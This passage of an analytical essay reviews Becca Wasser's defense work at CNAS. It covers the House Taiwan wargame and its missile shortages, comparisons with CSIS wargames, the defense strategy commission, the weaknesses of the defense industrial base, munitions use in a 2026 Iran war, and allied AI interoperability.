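| Aircraft | Over 90 lost | Over 150 lost |
| Submarines | 2 destroyed, 3 damaged | 15 lost |
| Aircraft carriers | 1 damaged | 1 lost |
| Other ships | 2 amphibious ships sunk | Over 100 surface ships lost |
| Bases and troops | Over 10 bases attacked | About 50,000 troops landed; over 40,000 lost in the landings and ground combat |

The House Select Committee on the CCP's own summary, *Congress Simulates Attack on Taiwan by Chinese Communist Party* (2023), reported 80 Chinese ships sunk. It counted only ships in the Taiwan Strait, which may explain the difference. Both numbers look more exact than they are. Luck matters in a real battle, and a model that leaves it out can't show how much better or worse the outcome might have been.

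The authors focused most on the missile results. Blue ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles in three days. Its long-range land-attack missiles would have lasted ten to fourteen days, a projection that extends past the end of the game.

### What the designers assumed

Pettyjohn and colleagues called the stalemate a good result for Blue compared with other exercises. They credited Blue's strategy and their own assumption that by 2027 the Pentagon had invested in munitions, base defenses and a more scattered force posture. They wrote that in reality some of these improvements were underway, but much remained to be done.

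This assumption makes the finding about missiles more convincing, because Blue ran out in three days even though the designers had assumed investments in munitions that the Pentagon might not make in time. The three-day figure still depends on the size of the stockpile the designers gave Blue and on how fast Blue chose to fire, so a more cautious team might have made the missiles last longer.

The same assumption weakens the paper's finding that scattered, well-protected bases put the United States in the best position to defend Taiwan. Blue had these bases from the start, and nobody played the same war without them, so the exercise could not show how much difference they made. The paper had to rely on earlier research for that. It also concluded that bombers and submarines were vital because they did most of the damage, but they did so partly because Blue had chosen a strategy built around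 bombers and undersea forces.

The authors wrote that tabletop exercises are "not intended to be predictive; rather, they are indicative," and that researchers should always test the results with further exercises and other analysis. Because they had run this exercise only once, they called its insights preliminary. They emphasized observations that other games and studies supported, and left economic warfare and the course of a long war for further research.

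The rule was sensible for advising Congress, but it meant the exercise added little evidence of its own. A result that surprised everyone would have been left for later study, and the results that reached the committee were ones CNAS already had good reason to believe.

The House exercise makes more sense as education, and Wasser called it "experiential learning" in the Washington Examiner's *House China Committee to engage in tabletop war game exercise*. Dougherty had complained, in an essay excerpted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2022), that nobody had acted on wargames that anticipated many of the problems of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the players in the House exercise were people who could act.

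This also made the game politically useful. Gallagher hoped it would give members "a sense of urgency," and the Hoover Institution's *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* described wargames as an effective tool in Gallagher's effort to build support for a tougher China policy. A week after the members ran out of missiles in the game, CNAS gave them a list of measures for the next defense bill. The game may have made this advice more persuasive without adding evidence for it.

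### What more games can fix

*The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025), a master's paper on US-China wargames, mainly criticizes CNAS for playing its game only once and stopping after six days, before the most important decisions. Breeze treated the 2022 and 2023 games as one. CNAS did run each game only once, but only the 2023 game ended on day six.

Breeze preferred the approach of CSIS, which ran its invasion game 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. In three runs using the assumptions CSIS thought most likely, the United States lost between 168 and 372 aircraft. In 18 runs with more pessimistic assumptions, it lost between 90 and 774. Someone who had seen only one of those 18 games could not have known whether its losses were typical. American long-range anti-ship missiles also ran out within a week in the games with CSIS's most likely assumptions. This supports the CNAS result,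 although both think tanks worked from public information.

CSIS later studied a blockade, another approach China might take. Cancian and Heginbotham reported on 26 games in *Lights Out?*. The team explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that most of the games fixed in advance how far each side would escalate. China's options ran from boarding merchant ships to a wider war, and the response ranged from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the mainland. The team also changed other assumptions to see which ones mattered. Each turn covered a week, and a game could last 20 weeks. The models calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate as a result.

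In one game, China attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity production fell to 35 percent of normal, then recovered as more convoys arrived. A six-day game would have ended before this recovery. The United States and Taiwan lost over a hundred merchant ships.

In five of the 26 games, players could choose how far to escalate. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), most were reluctant to escalate, but they made small escalations as signals and the other side answered in kind. Some teams found a way to limit the violence, but the two navies exchanged fire in all five games. These games support the idea that a conflict over Taiwan could grow beyond what either side wants, and they are better evidence for it than one televised game.

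Repeating a game shows how much the results vary with luck, with different players and with any assumption the designers change, but it can't correct an assumption that stays the same in every run. Breeze pointed out that the CSIS invasion games always assumed there were enough air-to-air missiles, so even a hundred runs would not have revealed a shortage. Seitz and Ji likewise said that playing again does little to fix biases that come from the players knowing it is a game.

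Comparing games by different designers can expose some of these shared assumptions. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024) reviewed Taiwan wargames held between 2016 and 2023, whose results ranged from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. It attributed the differences partly to what each game was designed to find out.

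## Turning analysis into advice on strategy, arms production and military AI

### A commission on defense strategy

The shortage of anti-ship missiles in the 2023 House exercise came up again in the final report of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024). Congress created the commission to review the Pentagon's 2022 strategy. Each party's leaders in Congress chose four of its eight members, all from outside government. Wasser was one of six staff members, and according to CNAS, she "authored key sections" of the report. The report does not credit sections to individual writers, and the eight commissioners endorsed all of its conclusions.

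The 2022 strategy called for a military that could fight one major war while deterring opportunistic attacks elsewhere. The commissioners thought this was too little because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were helping one another, so a war with one of them could spread to several regions. They wanted a force large enough to simultaneously protect the American homeland, lead the effort to deter China in the western Pacific, lead NATO's planning against Russia, and help partners in the Middle East defend against Iran.

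To pay for this, the commissioners asked for defense spending to grow by at least 3 to 5 percent after inflation in fiscal year 2025, followed by an effort comparable to that of the Cold War, when defense spending was between 4.9 and 16.9 percent of the economy. The projected share for 2025 was 3 percent. They wanted higher taxes and changes to entitlement programs to accompany the increase.

The commissioners also warned that in a war with China the United States could use up most of its munitions in three to four weeks, and its anti-ship missiles in a few days. They based this on the House exercise and the more thorough CSIS invasion games. They proposed "deterrence by endurance," which means convincing an enemy that the United States could keep replacing its losses through a long war.

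### Deterring China and Russia at once

In CNAS's *Campaign of Denial* (2023), published while the commission was at work, Wasser examined what the Pentagon could do with the forces it already had. She argued that it needed to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a Russian invasion of the Baltic states at the same time, by convincing both governments that an attack would fail.

Wasser proposed narrowing the Biden administration's policy of "campaigning," which meant linking peacetime military activities so that together they countered pressure from rivals. She thought the idea was so broad that it could tie up forces in activities that did nothing for deterrence. She wanted the Pentagon to concentrate on activities that prepared for one of the two wars. For example, an exercise could bring troops to a region when an attack seemed more likely and let them practice the missions they would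 have to carry out.

She compared the result to a puzzle. The military would show China and Russia some of the pieces, such as a new base or a rehearsed mission, without showing how they fit together. Commanders could combine the pieces differently at different times, giving the Pentagon several possible responses to a crisis.

Wasser herself wrote that the military lacked the kinds and numbers of forces it needed to deter both countries, but she argued that new ships and aircraft would not arrive soon, so the Pentagon had to get more out of what it had. The commissioners, who were thinking further ahead, wanted a larger force. Both positions can be right, but better exercises can only partly make up for missing units.

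The plan also required Washington to accept more risk in places such as the Middle East. In 2026, during the war with Iran, the Pentagon instead moved weapons stored in Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*.

Ziller (2025), in *A Hybrid Deterrence Model for Countering China*, objected more broadly that strategies of denial in general neglect the ideological and psychological reasons that might lead China's leaders to attack Taiwan. A government that believes it must take the island might attack despite poor odds. Ziller proposed adding threats of punishment to the military defenses.

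### Why industry fell behind

By 2025 Wasser had moved from studying the forces the United States would need to studying the factories that supply them. In CNAS's *From Production Lines to Front Lines*, published that year, she and Philip Sheers argued that the US defense industrial base could not meet current demand, let alone supply a war with China.

They traced the problem to the end of the Cold War. The Pentagon bought far fewer weapons, so the industry shrank and companies merged. To save money, the Pentagon also ordered weapons as it needed them instead of keeping large stocks or paying for spare production lines. Until recently, war planners did not consider whether industry could make what their plans required. Orders rose and fell, which gave companies little reason to invest.

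The commission had already collected figures showing that the defense sector had a net loss of more than 17,000 companies in five years, and that 42 percent of companies in one industry survey said they were the only eligible American supplier of some defense product. Trouble at just one of those firms could hold up a weapon.

Wasser and Sheers then considered what a war between great powers would demand of industry, and identified four qualities it would need:

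- **Capacity:** making enough weapons and equipment.
- **Responsiveness:** increasing production quickly at a decisive moment.
- **Flexibility:** making many kinds of weapons, from submarines to drones cheap enough to lose.
- **Resilience:** continuing to produce when an enemy or some other shock disrupts supplies.

Many of Wasser and Sheers's recommendations would shift risk from companies to the government. Under a multiyear contract, the Pentagon commits to several years of purchases, so a company can hire workers and buy machines with less fear that the orders will stop. The Pentagon could also let work begin before contract negotiations finish, and use options contracts to order more in a crisis. They also wanted federal incentives for reserve factory space and stocks of materials, second suppliers for some weapons, and more production with allies.

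On the podcast Building the Base, Wasser summed up the main limit on manufacturing as "it's the workforce, stupid." She and Sheers suggested using national service programs such as AmeriCorps to bring in new workers.

In a separate commentary, Wasser and Mara Rudman, one of the commissioners, argued that an industrial strategy would work only if the president made it a White House priority. In a CNAS series that followed Wasser and Sheers's report, Blume took a different view, arguing that the existing acquisition processes were adequate and that the Pentagon should concentrate on what it was buying (CNAS, 2026).

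Wasser and Sheers acknowledged that reform would take considerable time and money, but thought doing nothing would be far worse. Their case depends partly on a claim US officials were already making, that "production is deterrence." This is harder to test than the claim that industry is too slow, because production figures can show how long it takes to replace a missile but not whether faster replacement would lead Chinese leaders to call off an invasion.

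### What happened when demand rose

Artillery shells should be among the easier munitions to make in large numbers. According to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025), the Army was making 14,500 of its standard 155 mm shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By June 2025 it was making 40,000 a month, and it expected to reach its target of 100,000 only a few months after the October deadline. In July 2026, however, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported an inspector general's finding that contractor problems had slowed the increase in production, and that the United States and its allies could run short of shells in a future conflict as a result.

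Production nearly tripled, so the industry could respond to some extent. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Washington gave similar support after 2022 to programs that expanded successfully and programs that did not, and the difference came from decisions made before the war. For example, the Army had not bought a Stinger anti-aircraft missile in 18 years, and restarting production proved difficult. This supports Wasser and Sheers's call for steady orders, because it suggests that emergency money comes too late once a production line has closed.

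The Iran war was a larger test. JINSA (2026), an advocacy institute that favors larger stockpiles, estimated how many munitions the United States had fired. CSIS compiled the production figures in *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* and *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down incoming missiles, while Tomahawks attack targets on land.

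| Weapon | Fired at or against Iran | Share of prewar stock | Recent yearly production or capacity | Planned yearly production or capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | About 1,200 | 52% | About 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 200 | 52% | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | 850 | 27% | Under 200 | Over 1,000 |

These counts are approximate. JINSA's figures imply that about 185 THAAD interceptors were left, but CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the number at about 250. CSIS also estimated that the United States had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks.

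Allies also order Patriot interceptors, so American forces receive only part of what the factories make. American forces took delivery of only 172 in fiscal year 2026, according to CSIS figures in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Replacing 1,200 at that rate would take about seven years, but CSIS expected larger deliveries to restore the stockpile in 2029.

The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawk missiles in its 2027 budget, but CSIS did not expect the first of them until March 2030, after 34 months of production. CSIS blamed the low recent output on small past orders, the problem Wasser and Sheers described.

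Cost made the shortage worse. In March 2026, Senator Roger Wicker complained that the United States was using $4 million Patriot missiles against Iranian drones that cost a fraction as much (Cronkite News, 2026). The commission had warned about the same imbalance in 2024, after American forces used expensive munitions against cheaper targets in the Red Sea.

Accounts differ on how much the shortage limited the war. A May analysis concluded that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible scenario against Iran, and that the danger lay in a future conflict with China, according to PBS News' *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons* (2026). But CFR cited reports that President Donald Trump had called off a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors.

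The war shows that even a much weaker opponent than China could use up interceptors far faster than industry could replace them. It does not confirm the House exercise's result for anti-ship missiles, because interceptors do a different job and the number fired at Iranian missiles is weak evidence of how long a supply of anti-ship missiles would last against a Chinese fleet.

CFR's *Out of Ammo* (2026) covers anti-ship weapons for the defense of Taiwan. It argues that the United States cannot expand production of its existing advanced systems enough within two years, and recommends buying large numbers of cheaper precision weapons. Wasser and Sheers also wanted cheap weapons alongside advanced ones, but they proposed reforming the whole industrial base, which the CFR study leaves out because reform would take too long.

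### Is industry catching up?

CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, a July 2026 progress report, provides the best evidence of improvement. It found that about 10,000 new firms had entered the defense market in two years and that the Pentagon had made meaningful progress through investment and changes to how it buys weapons. Co-author Jerry McGinn said "the trends are moving in the right direction" (Peck, 2026, *US industrial base is becoming stronger for wartime production, study finds*).

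The Pentagon had also begun to do some of what Wasser and Sheers recommended. The planned increases in missile production depend on purchase commitments of up to seven years, which provide the kind of steady demand they had asked for. It would be hard to show that their report caused this, since the commission and others had wanted the same thing and the Iran war made the need obvious.

New firms and contracts mostly indicate future production. CSIS found that industry still had "a long way to go" on manufacturing lead times, stockpiles of munitions and materials, and supply chain security. These are close to what Wasser and Sheers meant by responsiveness and resilience, so the study largely supports their diagnosis, while showing that the government has started to act on it. The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2026) also called for evaluating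 industrial capacity differently, because a long, large war would strain American industry in ways it had not experienced since World War II.

### Allies with different AI

Wasser and Sheers wanted allies to help design weapons from the start, partly so that their forces could use them together. *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (Wasser and Wallin, 2025), published in Foreign Policy in February, applied a similar concern to artificial intelligence. Josh Wallin, a CNAS colleague of Wasser's, studied autonomous systems.

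Wasser and Wallin argued that Western countries are especially good at fighting in coalitions, but that this depends on interoperability, the ability of different forces to operate together. Allies found interoperability difficult even before the recent advances in machine learning. Now each country is building its own AI tools, which may not work with other countries' tools. Wasser and Wallin wanted allies to lay the foundations for interoperability before a war begins.

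Suppose two allied navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats. The navies trained their software on different images, so one boat identifies a vessel as a warship and the other as a fishing boat. One government also allows its boat to fire without further approval, while the other requires an officer to decide. Sharing images might fix the software, but the governments would still have to agree on who can authorize an attack.

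Wallin examined the technical side in a later report of his own, which covered systems within the US military. In announcing the report, CNAS (2025) explained that human crews can coordinate through training, communication and intuition, but developers have to program coordination into autonomous systems in advance. The problem is probably harder among allies, who also have to agree to share data and technology.

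*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already raised this concern. It argued that the data and resources AI requires could make it harder for allies to share the work, that faster combat could leave them less time to make decisions together, and that adversaries could use AI to make them distrust one another.

The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* suggested that AI could help coalitions by connecting forces that have long struggled with different procedures and systems. But software can combine allied information only if the allies let it use their data, so the benefit depends on much of the preparation that Wasser and Wallin recommended.

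### Bloomberg Economics

Wasser's commentary for Bloomberg, whose customers work largely in finance and business, has covered the cost of military plans and the effects of supply shortages. In a December 2025 interview, she discussed Trump's proposed defense against missiles and aircraft. The CNAS summary described the project as an enormous task and the president's spending target as probably just a fraction of the final price. This estimate can't be checked yet because the government is still far from a final price.

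On August 9, 2026, Wasser and Mark Kimmitt, a retired brigadier general, told Bloomberg that the United States had used at least half of its stockpile of Patriot interceptors in the Iran conflict, according to CNAS's *U.S. Weapons Crunch Raises Risks Beyond Iran* (2026). JINSA had estimated 52 percent in July, and Semafor's *Alarm over dwindling US stockpiles* reported a CSIS estimate of nearly two-thirds. Both estimates support "at least half," which was a fairly cautious description.

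They also said that the shortage would force harder choices about supplies for allies, including Ukraine. Washington already faced such choices. Axios reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky had written to Trump in May urgently requesting interceptors, but that Iran had taken priority. Japan was waiting for 400 Tomahawks, and CSIS noted reports that the Pentagon might delay them to refill its own stockpile first.
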